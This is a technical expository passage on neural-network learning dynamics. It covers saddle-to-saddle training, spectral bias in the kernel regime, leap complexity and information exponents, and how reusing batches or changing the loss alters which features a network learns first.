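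There are other ways to embed the narrow network. For any activation function, the wider network can contain an exact copy of an existing unit, with the original's outgoing weights split between the two. If the units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, the copy can also be scaled. In a linear network, the new unit can be any combination of the others. Fukumizu and Amari described the silent unit and the exact copy in 2000. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, the saddles near the path came from silent units, scaled copies or combinations, never from exact copies.

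Fixed points show where training might pause but not how it gets from one pause to the next. To explain this movement, Zhang and colleagues use invariant manifolds, sets of weight settings that gradient flow cannot leave once inside. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical for the rest of training, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. Silent units, proportional ReLU units, and linear units that are combinations of others also stay that way during training and are similarly redundant. A network's effective width is the number of units it would need with the redundant ones removed.

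Near a saddle of effective width 1, a small disturbance breaks one of the constraints that made units redundant. The weights then move along the manifold of effective width 2, where all the other constraints still hold, until they approach the best solution with two units. If that solution fits the data, training ends. Otherwise, training pauses near another saddle, and the process repeats with three units. Random starting weights never lie exactly on such a manifold, so the actual path can only run close to it.

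In this account, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units, so simplicity depends on the architecture.

| Architecture | Unit | What increases from stage to stage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network | Hidden neuron | Rank, the number of modes that the network combines |
| ReLU network | Hidden neuron | Number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional network | Kernel | Number of different kernels |
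| Self-attention | Attention head | Number of heads in use |

This kind of simplicity may not match what a person would find simple. A convolutional network would learn a green background before the shape of a duck if it needs fewer kernels to detect the green than the shape. Someone would have to establish whether it does for that particular network and set of images.

### Time separation set by the data

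The account so far doesn't explain why a network would add one unit's worth of complexity at a time. A disturbance at a saddle could break many constraints at once, and training would then skip the intermediate stages. Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that prevent this.

In a two-layer linear network with small weights, the network's output is negligible, and the weight equations reduce to

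$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\Sigma^{yx}u_i,\qquad \frac{du_i}{dt}=(\Sigma^{yx})^{T}v_i$$

Every hidden unit obeys the same pair of equations, so all the units grow together in the same directions, the singular vectors of the input-output correlation matrix. If the starting weights have size $\varepsilon$, the part along a mode of strength $s$ grows like $\varepsilon e^{st}$. The strongest mode, of strength $s_1$, reaches a size of about 1 at $T=\ln(1/\varepsilon)/s_1$. At that moment the next mode, of strength $s_2$, has reached

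$$\varepsilon\,e^{s_2T}=\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that everything outside the strongest mode is at most this large, up to a constant factor. If this remainder is small, the weights are nearly rank one and the network runs close to the manifold of effective width 1. The table gives the remainder for two starting sizes.

| $s_2/s_1$ | Remainder for $\varepsilon=0.001$ | Remainder for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ |
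|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

When the weights start at 0.001 and the second singular value is half the first, the second mode's weights are only about 0.03 times as large as the first's when the first mode emerges, and the stages are distinct. When the ratio of singular values is 0.9, the second mode's weights are already half as large as the first's at that point, and the two drops in the loss overlap. Reducing that fraction to 0.03 would require starting weights of about $10^{-15}$. The second mode's strength, as opposed to its weights, is 0.001 at a ratio of 0.5 and 0.25 at a ratio of 0.9. If the two singular values are equal, the network goes from rank zero to rank two in one step.

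After the first drop, the same argument applies to the correlations that the network has not yet captured. Near a saddle of rank $r$, the weights again follow a linear system, with $\Sigma^{yx}$ replaced by these remaining correlations, and their strongest mode grows fastest. An exact forecast would therefore require recomputing the remaining correlations at each saddle. With whitened inputs, this just removes the modes already learned, but with correlated inputs, it can change the order in which the other modes are learned.

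In this linear case, the data determine the learning order if the weights start small. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on MNIST by training linear and ReLU networks to tell apart two digits, with one output per digit and starting weights of typical size $10^{-6}$. The loss dropped twice, each time as one singular value of the first layer's weights grew. The singular value that should govern the second plateau, computed from the data, was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 and 1.38 for 3 and 5. The second plateau was longer for 3 and 5, which are harder to distinguish. Across four pairs of digits, the plateau lengths in the linear network approximately matched those expected from the singular values. This supports forecasting when a two-step task will finish, but a test with only two steps is weak evidence about the order in which many competing features are learned.

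### Time separation set by the starting weights

The other mechanism appears when the function that a unit computes is quadratic in its incoming weights. This covers networks that square their hidden activity. It also covers linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the usual normalizing function, where a head's key weights multiply its query weights. Near zero, the growth of a unit then resembles $dv/dt=v^2$, whose solution is

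$$v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}$$

If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at $t=999$, when the second has only reached 0.004. The first unit's lead has grown from 25% to a factor of 250. If both units grew exponentially at the same rate, as in the linear case, the lead would stay at 25%. Zhang and colleagues show that when the weights of one unit reach a size of about 1, all the other units are still about as small as they were at the start. The units therefore grow large one at a time, with a plateau between one and the next.

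In the linear case, a plateau between two drops means that the data contain modes of different strength. In the quadratic case, when Zhang and colleagues made all the relevant strengths in the data equal, the plateaus became shorter but did not disappear. The network still learned the equal components one at a time, and because nothing in the data ranked them, their order must depend on the random starting weights. Someone who knew only the data could predict that learning would happen in stages, but not the order of those stages. When the strengths differ, the data also influence how fast a unit grows, so they can help predict the order, though not with certainty.

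Network width also affects the two mechanisms differently. Once a linear network has enough units to learn every mode, adding more hardly changes its loss curve, because all the units grow in the same directions. In the quadratic case, adding units narrows the gaps between the largest random starting weights, so the leading unit starts less far ahead of the others. The simulations matched these predictions, and adding attention heads shortened the plateaus.

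Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus in both cases, though at intermediate sizes the network still learns roughly in order of increasing complexity. Plateaus can also appear without a small start. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large weights of low rank, close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss first fell exponentially, then showed plateaus and drops. If the starting rank already equalled the rank of the task, only the exponential fall remained. The network was still learning features, so the smooth exponential loss curve that many researchers read as a sign of lazy training can be misleading.

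The theory does not predict what a two-layer tanh network does after the first drop in its loss. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the weights at first become rank one, as in a linear network. But proportional tanh units do not stay proportional, so rank-one weights do not form an invariant manifold that would lead the network towards a saddle with one effective unit. Zhang and colleagues describe their arguments about the path as partly heuristic. They proved that the fixed points and manifolds exist for deep networks, but analysed growth near a saddle only in two-layer ones.

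### Deep nonlinear networks: the first escape and the rest

For deep nonlinear networks, the proofs mostly concern how the network leaves the origin. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analyse ReLU networks with very small starting weights. Near the origin, the weights change direction much faster than they change size, so they first turn towards an escape direction and then grow along it, at a speed that depends on the direction. They prove that in the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer $\ell$, the second singular value is smaller than the first by a factor of order $\ell^{1/4}$. This is a weak guarantee, since $\ell^{1/4}$ is 2 at layer 16 and reaches 10 only at layer 10,000.

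The early layers need not be close to rank one. For eight points evenly spaced on a circle with alternating labels, the best rank-one direction in a three-layer network has a speed of 0.414, while a direction with a rank-two first layer reaches 0.5. In simulations, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction. On MNIST, a six-layer network passed two saddles. After the first saddle, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second appeared towards the end of training.

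Bantzis and colleagues add that finding the fastest escape direction is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even if researchers knew that a network escapes in the fastest direction, they therefore could not always predict efficiently what it will learn first.

The length of the first plateau is the subject of Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. Their result covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, squared loss and a single output. Let $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the others with weights of ordinary size, and let $\Gamma$ measure how strongly the target varies with the input on average. Up to constants, the time to escape is

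$$\frac1\Gamma\ \ (r=1),\qquad \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=2),\qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}}\ \ (r\ge3)$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\Gamma=1$, this gives about 7 for two small layers, 1,000 for three and a million for four. The scaling depends on the number of layers that start small, and the total depth changes only the constants. The theory requires $\Gamma>0$, so it does not cover a target such as "exactly one of these two inputs is positive", which has no linear correlation with balanced inputs. The theory of leap complexity deals with such targets.

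Rawal and DeWeese also find that when the target is made of several nonlinear features, a network with one output learns them all in a single escape from the saddle rather than one at a time, in proportions that the target and the input correlations fix in advance. Zhang and colleagues note something similar for fully connected linear networks with a single output, whose only saddle is at the origin. On Waterbirds, such a network would first learn a blend of bird and background. The diagonal network's plateau, where it relies on the background alone, therefore depends on each input having its own weights.

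Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, go beyond the first escape by studying networks with ReLU-like units near saddles where some hidden neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that a network starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while its small weights remain small and settle into a direction. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle with the same kind of structure, and the neurons that had been silent before the escape stayed silent until it arrived. Kumar and Haupt say they cannot prove this. They use the idea to build neuron pursuit, a training method that starts with one neuron per layer and alternates between training the network and adding a neuron with carefully chosen weights.

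The full course of training in deep nonlinear networks is therefore still a conjecture. Bantzis and colleagues expect a deep ReLU network to fit the data with functions of gradually increasing bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of values to which the input can be reduced at some step while still computing the function. They suspect that clear stages require great depth as well as small weights, since their six-layer network had more distinct plateaus than a four-layer one. One thing missing from Zhang and colleagues' account is a measure of how close the weights must be to an invariant manifold to reach the next saddle before drifting away. It is also unknown whether the next saddle depends only on the current one. If it depends on earlier saddles too, predicting what a network learns third would require knowing the whole path up to that point.

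## Spectral bias: the order fixed by a network's kernel

In the lazy regime, a deep nonlinear network becomes solvable, because its training equation splits into independent components, each with its own speed.

### From a network to a fixed kernel

Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$ and $w_0$ for its starting weights. For small changes in the weights,

$$f_w(x)\approx f_{w_0}(x)+\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

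The gradient $\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)$ lists how much the output on $x$ would change if each weight changed slightly. It depends on $x$ but no longer on the current weights. With half the squared error, averaged over $n$ training examples, as the loss, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_w f(x_i)$$

Multiplying both sides by $\nabla_w f(x)$ shows how the output on any input changes:

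$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x')$$

$K$ is the kernel. It is large when the outputs on $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same weights in the same way.

This equation is exact for any network under gradient flow, as long as $K$ is computed from the current weights. The difficulty, according to *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that $K$ changes too. Its rate of change depends on the network's second derivatives, whose rate of change depends on the third derivatives, and so on. The lazy approximation ends this chain by holding $K$ at its starting value. A theorem from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) justifies this approximation for very wide networks. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, with suitably scaled random weights, the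 starting kernel stops depending on the random draw, and the kernel stays nearly constant during training. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the guarantee covers training up to some fixed time.

With $K$ fixed, one looks for functions $\phi$ that the kernel only rescales:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)\,\phi(x_i)=\lambda\,\phi(x)$$

These are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of $\phi$. The error on the training set is a sum of eigenfunctions, each with some coefficient $a$. Substituting this sum into the training equation gives a separate equation for each coefficient:

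$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\lambda a,\qquad a(t)=a(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

The error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ halves every $\ln 2/\lambda$ units of time. The half-life is 0.69 for an eigenvalue of 1 and 69 for an eigenvalue of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.01, these half-lives take about 69 and 6,900 steps, respectively.

In the lazy regime, the error along each eigenfunction falls fastest at the start, so there are no plateaus. The half-life of this error doesn't depend on the size of the target's component along that eigenfunction, whereas in a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, a stronger association with the target speeds up learning. The one-layer linear network is a special case of the kernel equation, with $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$. This kernel's eigenvalues are the variances of the input patterns, so those variances set the network's learning rates.

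### Why smooth functions usually come first

Suppose two training inputs resemble each other. The kernel is 1.01 between each input and itself and 0.99 between the two, so a training step on one moves both outputs by almost the same amount. One eigenfunction takes the same value on both inputs and has eigenvalue $(1.01+0.99)/2=1$, and the other takes opposite values and has eigenvalue $(1.01-0.99)/2=0.01$. If the targets are 3 and 1 and the outputs start at zero, then after 5 time units the outputs are about 2.04 and 1.94. The network has learned the average and hardly any of the difference. After 200 time units, the outputs are about 2.86 and 1.14.

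A smooth function takes similar values on similar inputs, so the training updates from neighbouring examples add up, while for a rapidly oscillating function they mostly cancel. For inputs spread evenly around a circle of circumference 1, the eigenfunctions of any kernel that depends only on distance are sine and cosine waves. With a bell-shaped kernel of width 0.1, a wave with one cycle has an eigenvalue about 114 times that of a wave with five cycles, so the network learns the one-cycle wave about 114 times faster.

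The kernels of standard networks are also larger for more similar inputs. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) give the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. For inputs of equal length and no bias terms, a training step on one input moves the output on that input about 6.3 times as much as the output on an input at right angles to it, and does not move the output on the opposite input. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that wide networks train separately along each of the kernel's eigenfunctions, at a rate set by its eigenvalue. They also showed that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the network learns spherical harmonics of low degree, the sphere's equivalent of slow waves, more easily than those of high degree.

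However, functions with large eigenvalues do not have to be smooth. If the kernel on the circle were $K(x,x')=\cos(10\pi(x-x'))$, for example, the network could learn only waves with five cycles.

### The sine-wave experiments

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues introduced the term "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), where they reported the effect in ordinary ReLU networks. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50. They used 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and trained for 80,000 steps of the Adam optimizer on the full data set. The network learned the low frequencies first, even in a second version where the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest.

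A fixed kernel would produce this insensitivity to amplitude, but the experiment does not show that the kernel was fixed. The weights grew during training, and Rahaman and colleagues based their explanation on this growth, since a ReLU network needs larger weights to express high frequencies.

They also tested a network on images of handwritten digits, adding a wave to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise hurt the network's best performance on clean labels. With high-frequency noise, the error on clean labels fell early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. In a related test, they measured frequency using the eigenfunctions of a bell-shaped kernel on the digits, and the network matched the clean labels at around step 200, before it had learned the noise.

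Spectral bias depends on how smooth the target function is in the network's input coordinates. Rahaman and colleagues placed a one-dimensional signal along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained a network on the two coordinates. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the high frequencies, because a rapid change along a winding curve can be a slow change across the plane. For an image classifier, the average greenness of a picture is a very smooth function of the pixels, while the outline of a duck is not, even if people find ducks easier to describe.

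### Training time and sample size

So far, "first" has meant early in training on a fixed set of examples. A network can also learn some components from few examples and others only from many. If a lazy network starts with zero output and trains until it fits every training label, it ends at the solution of kernel regression, a standard method that predicts with a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training points. The error on the training set is then zero along every eigenfunction, but some error on new inputs remains.

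Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculate how this test error depends on the number of examples. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues for the whole population of inputs and $v_i$ the coefficient of the target along eigenfunction $i$. Their result can be rearranged as

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}=n,\qquad E_i=C\,v_i^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2$$

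The first equation determines $\kappa$, which shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. $E_i$ is the average test error along component $i$, and the factor $C$ is the same for every component. The fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ is how much of component $i$ the network has learned, and these fractions add up to $n$.

As an illustration, suppose ten components have eigenvalue 1 and a thousand have eigenvalue 0.001.

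| Training examples | Learned fraction of each strong component | Learned fraction of each weak component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% |

A weak component takes a thousand times longer to learn than a strong one because its eigenvalue is a thousand times smaller. Learning the weak components also requires about a thousand examples, because there are a thousand of them to tell apart. With 100 examples, the network eventually fits all 100 labels perfectly but learns only 9% of each weak component, and training longer would not help. If the intended feature lay in those components, the designers would need more examples.

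When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, the network learns components in distinct stages as the number of examples grows. In $d$ dimensions there are roughly $d^k/k!$ components of degree $k$, so for $d=30$ there are about 30 of degree one, 450 of degree two and 4,500 of degree three. Bordelon and colleagues show that with a number of examples of order $d^{\,\ell}$, the network has learned the components of degree below $\ell$, is learning those of degree $\ell$ and has learned nothing of higher degree. In a test with a bell-shaped kernel and 20-dimensional data, the error dropped sharply near 20 examples and again near 210, which are the numbers of components of degree one and two.

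Bordelon and colleagues also compared the theory with trained networks, including a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units and a four-layer one with 500 units per layer. The test errors closely followed the predicted curves, as did those of a network trained on subsets drawn from 8,000 MNIST images. The MNIST prediction required the labels of all 8,000 images, including the test images, and the eigenvalues of the 8,000 × 8,000 kernel matrix built from them. The theory therefore explains the MNIST learning curve but could not have predicted it from the training set alone.

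The formula also shows which tasks suit a kernel. With plentiful data, the error left in a component is proportional to $(v_i/\lambda_i)^2$. If two components contribute equally to the target but one has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller, its remaining error is 10,000 times larger. A task is well aligned with the kernel if most of the target lies along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. This property is called task-model alignment, as in the title of the follow-up paper *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020). In the table, a target made only of strong components needs about 100 examples, while a target made of weak ones needs about 1,000.

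### Computing the eigenvalues from the data

Karkada and colleagues replace the large kernel matrix with a formula. They consider kernels that do not change when all the inputs are rotated together, which include those of infinitely wide multi-layer perceptrons. Their formula needs two ingredients. One is the variance $\gamma_i$ of the data along each principal direction, the directions in which the inputs vary independently, ordered from most to least variable. The other is a list of coefficients $c_\ell$, which come from writing the kernel as a power series in $x\cdot x'$ for inputs of typical length. Each eigenfunction is then approximately a polynomial in the coordinates along the principal directions, and its eigenvalue is

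$$\lambda\approx c_\ell\,\gamma_1^{\alpha_1}\gamma_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the polynomial's degree in direction $i$ and $\ell$ is its total degree. For a bell-shaped kernel of width $\sigma$, $c_\ell$ is proportional to $\sigma^{-2\ell}$.

For $\sigma^2=10$ and two directions with variances 1 and 0.05, the eigenvalue is, up to a common factor, 0.1 for a linear function of the first direction, 0.01 for a quadratic function of the first and 0.005 for a linear function of the second. This kernel therefore favours a quadratic function of the high-variance direction over a linear function of the low-variance one.

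Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data, in the limit of very wide kernels or coefficients that shrink very fast. They then test it on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic pictures of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The predicted eigenvalues are close to the measured ones, and the predicted and measured eigenfunctions largely coincide.

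Karkada and colleagues predict whole learning curves by putting these eigenvalues into the theory of test error, along with the target's coefficients, which they estimate from 80,000 labelled images. The predicted curves matched the measured test error well on tasks that included telling vehicles from animals and telling even house numbers from odd ones. The method forecasts learning speeds from unlabelled images, but it needs many labels to forecast the error on a particular task.

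The formula failed when the kernel was too narrow, and it became less accurate as the data became less Gaussian, from CIFAR-10 through SVHN and MNIST to a table of mushroom characteristics. For the kernel of a ReLU network, the variance must also be spread over enough directions. Karkada and colleagues measure this spread by an effective dimension and suggest about 20 as a rule of thumb for kernels with a similar sharp peak. Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have an effective dimension of about 9. The good match for the ReLU kernel on ImageNet came after they partly evened out the variances and scaled every image to the same length, which raised the effective dimension to about 40.

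### The same speeds for every task

The eigenvalues of a fixed kernel depend on the inputs and the architecture. The labels do not enter the equation for $\phi$ and $\lambda$. The target determines how much of each component the network has to learn, but not how fast the error in that component decays.

In the two-number version of Waterbirds, the background acts as a shortcut, and it again enters at three times the strength of the bird. When a one-layer linear network is trained from zero to report the bird, the eigenvalues are about 9.8 and 0.17. The fast direction is mostly background and has a half-life of 0.07, while the slow direction is mostly bird and has a half-life of 4.0. When the background and bird disagree, the network's answer matches the background until about $t=3.2$ and the bird after that.

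If the same pictures are labeled by background instead, the eigenvalues are still 9.8 and 0.17, but the network classifies correctly almost from the beginning because most of the new target lies along the fast direction. In the lazy regime, the network learns the background quickly because it varies strongly in the pictures, and would learn it at the same speed even if it predicted the label badly. In the rich regime, the order computed from the starting kernel may no longer hold.

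## How simple features make complex ones learnable

In the lazy regime, the error in each component shrinks at its own rate, regardless of what the network has already learned. In the rich regime, learning one feature can make another easier to learn. Theorists study this effect with tasks in which the label depends on only a few of many inputs, so the main difficulty is finding those few.

### What the first gradient contains

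Suppose each example has $d$ independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product $x_1x_2x_3$. The product is +1 if an even number of the three inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. Functions like this, which depend only on whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is even or odd, are called parities. XOR is the parity of two inputs.

All the inputs are equally strong and uncorrelated, so only the labels carry information about which three matter. A kernel method cannot concentrate on those three because its features are fixed. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) prove in *SGD learning on neural networks* that any method linear in fixed features needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn a degree-three target, even if the target also contains simpler terms.

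A network that learns features can do better. Take one hidden unit that contributes $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to the output, where $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function and each incoming weight starts at about $\pm1/\sqrt d$. The network's output is near zero at the start, so with squared error, gradient descent pushes $w_i$ in proportion to the average over examples of

$$a\;y\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$$

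The labels therefore affect the update only through their correlations with functions of the input. If the label is $x_1$, then $y\,x_1$ is always 1 and the update to $w_1$ is of order 1. If the label is $x_1x_2x_3$, then $y\,x_1=x_2x_3$, which averages to zero. The update to $w_1$ then comes only from the part of $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ that varies with $x_2x_3$. A Taylor expansion gives its size as $\sigma'''(0)\,w_2w_3$, which is of order $1/d$, or about 0.01 with 100 inputs.

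For a product of $k$ inputs, Abbe and colleagues estimate the push at about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ on the relevant weights and $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ on the others. Each example also moves every weight by a random amount of order 1. Averaging over $N$ examples reduces this noise to about $1/\sqrt N$, which is smaller than the push on the relevant weights once $N$ exceeds $d^{\,k-1}$. This rough argument gives 10,000 examples for a product of three among 100 inputs and a million for a product of four.

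### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved the corresponding result for a single hidden direction. Online stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one step per example and never reuses an example. Let $m$ be the overlap between the network's learned direction and the hidden one, with $m=1$ a perfect match. A random start gives an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$. In their setting, the loss averaged over all possible examples depends only on $m$, and the information exponent is the degree of the first non-zero term after the constant in its Taylor expansion around $m=0$. With exponent 1, the loss already slopes towards the hidden direction at $m=0$, while with exponent 3 the slope and the curvature are both zero there.

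For Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on the component $z$ along the hidden direction, the exponent is the lowest degree of any Hermite polynomial that correlates with the label. These polynomials are $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on, and they are uncorrelated with one another. The function $z^3$ has exponent 1, because $z^3\cdot z$ averages to 3. Subtracting $3z$ removes that correlation and raises the exponent to 3.

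| Label | Information exponent | Examples needed, up to constants and extra logarithms | For $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh z$ | 1 | $d$ | 1,000 |
| $z^2-1$ | 2 | $d\ln d$ | 7,000 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 1 million |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 1 billion |

Ben Arous and colleagues also show that once the overlap is no longer tiny, the network needs at most on the order of $d$ more examples to finish learning. For exponents of 2 and above, it therefore uses almost all its data in the initial search for the hidden direction.

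### A staircase and a bare product

Now compare the bare product $x_1x_2x_3$ with the target

$$y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$$

Abbe and colleagues call a target of this form a staircase. It contains the same three-way product, but each term after the first multiplies the previous one by a new input. The table gives the approximate size of the push on each weight of a hidden unit when $d=100$ and the weights start at about 0.1.

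| Stage | Terms still to learn | Push on $w_1$ | Push on $w_2$ | Push on $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase, at the start | all three | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Staircase, after learning $x_1$ | $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Staircase, after learning $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bare product, at the start | $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At the start, $x_1$ is the only single input that correlates with the staircase. The push on $w_2$ comes from the term $x_1x_2$ and is proportional to $w_1$, which is still small. The push on $w_3$ involves products of two small weights. It is about the same size as the push on the weights of the 97 irrelevant inputs, so training does not yet favor $x_3$ over them.

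Then $w_1$ grows and the network fits the term $x_1$. The gradient on $w_2$ is still proportional to $w_1$, which is now of order 1, so the gradient is about ten times larger. Once a hidden unit responds to $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ is almost as easy to learn as a linear one. When $w_2$ has grown too, the same happens for $x_3$. Each step takes on the order of $d$ examples.

The bare product has no such starting point. The update to each relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other two, so all three have to grow together, slowly at first and then faster. Online SGD needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to learn the bare product, compared with $d$ for the staircase. With 1,000 inputs, that is on the order of a million examples instead of a multiple of 1,000. The input-output correlation matrix is also zero for the bare product, a case that Rawal and DeWeese's escape time does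 not cover.

### Leap complexity

Abbe and colleagues generalize the comparison with a quantity called leap complexity. They write the target as a sum of products of inputs and order the products so that the largest number of inputs any product adds to those already seen is as small as possible. That number is the leap. The staircase has leap 1, $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 2, and the bare product has leap 3. For Gaussian inputs, a Hermite polynomial of degree $k$ in one new input counts as $k$ inputs, so for a single hidden direction the leap equals the information exponent. Unlike the information exponent, which describes only the start of training, the leap also covers every later stage.

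Their main conjecture is that online SGD learns a target of leap $L$ in about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Each step takes about $d$ operations per hidden unit, so the total computing time grows as $d^{\max(L,\,2)}$. The size of a term's coefficient changes only the constant in front of these powers. When the input dimension $d$ is large enough, a simple term with a small coefficient is therefore learned before a complicated one with a large coefficient.

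One simulation trained a network with $d = 100$ inputs and 300 hidden units on a target with four products. These contain the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, so they add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs in turn. The network learned the products in that order, in roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, and the error plateaued before each drop.

The conjecture has been proved only for two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs and particular families of targets, with the layers trained one after the other and an extra rule that keeps the weights from growing too large. The conjecture itself excludes a negligible set of coefficients, because some staircases with exactly balanced terms are known to be harder to learn when the inputs are ±1.

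A simple term helps only if it shares inputs with the complicated one. The target $x_4+x_1x_2x_3$ still has leap 3, because knowing $x_4$ doesn't help find the other three inputs. Similarly, a network that classifies birds can improve early by using a background unrelated to the bird's shape, but this doesn't make the shape easier to learn. Researchers have used XOR tasks to study whether such a simple feature also makes the intended one harder to learn.

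### Reusing examples and changing the loss

These requirements assume squared error and a fresh example at every step. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that training on the same examples twice can greatly reduce them. In one simulation, a single hidden unit was trained on the target $z^3-3z$ with batches of 15,000 examples, each with 5,000 Gaussian inputs. The unit's weights overlapped clearly with the hidden direction after two steps when every step used the same batch, but did not align with it at all when every step used a new batch.

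The first step adds each training input to the weights, scaled in proportion to its label. The weights still have no overlap with the hidden direction, but the unit's activation on each training example has shifted in proportion to that example's label. When the next step reuses the same examples, $\sigma'$ depends on the label, so the update contains correlations between the input and nonlinear functions of the label. Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress. On new examples, the shift would be unrelated to the labels, so the first step would not help.

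For $y=z^3-3z$, the average of $yz$ is zero, but the average of $y^3z$ is 324. Cubing the label gives more weight to examples with extreme labels, which reveal the hidden direction. When $z$ is between −2 and 2, so is the label, but the label is 18 at $z=3$ and −18 at $z=-3$.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure of difficulty called the generative exponent, which is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. For $z^3-3z$, it is 1. If the generative exponent is $k^\star$, two broad classes of efficient algorithms need on the order of $d^{\,k^\star/2}$ examples, and the paper gives an algorithm that succeeds with $d^{\max(1,\,k^\star/2)}$. Brute-force search would need only about $d$ examples but is far too slow to run.

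Changing the loss can have the same effect as transforming the labels. With absolute error instead of squared error, the first update depends only on the sign of the label. For $y=z^3-3z$, the average of $\text{sign}(y)\,z$ is about −0.44, so the first gradient already contains the hidden direction.

Transforming the label doesn't help with a parity of ±1 inputs. The label takes only two values, so any function of it is linear in it and adds no new correlations. The target $x_1x_2x_3$ with Gaussian inputs has a similar problem. Flipping the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ together leaves the target unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with $x_1$ alone. For such targets, Dandi and colleagues prove that no fixed number of gradient steps finds the hidden inputs, even if the steps reuse a batch whose size is proportional to $d$.

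Reusing examples can therefore reverse the order of learning. Consider a target with two hidden directions,

$$y=(z_1^3-3z_1)+(z_2^2-1)$$

With fresh examples, the network finds $z_2$ after about $d\ln d$ examples and $z_1$ only after about $d^2$. With a reused batch, the theorem of Dandi and colleagues implies that two steps can find $z_1$, because the average of $y^3z_1$ is again 324. The network does not find $z_2$ in any fixed number of steps, because the target has the same value for $z_2$ and $-z_2$. Predicting which feature the network learns first therefore requires knowing whether training reuses examples.

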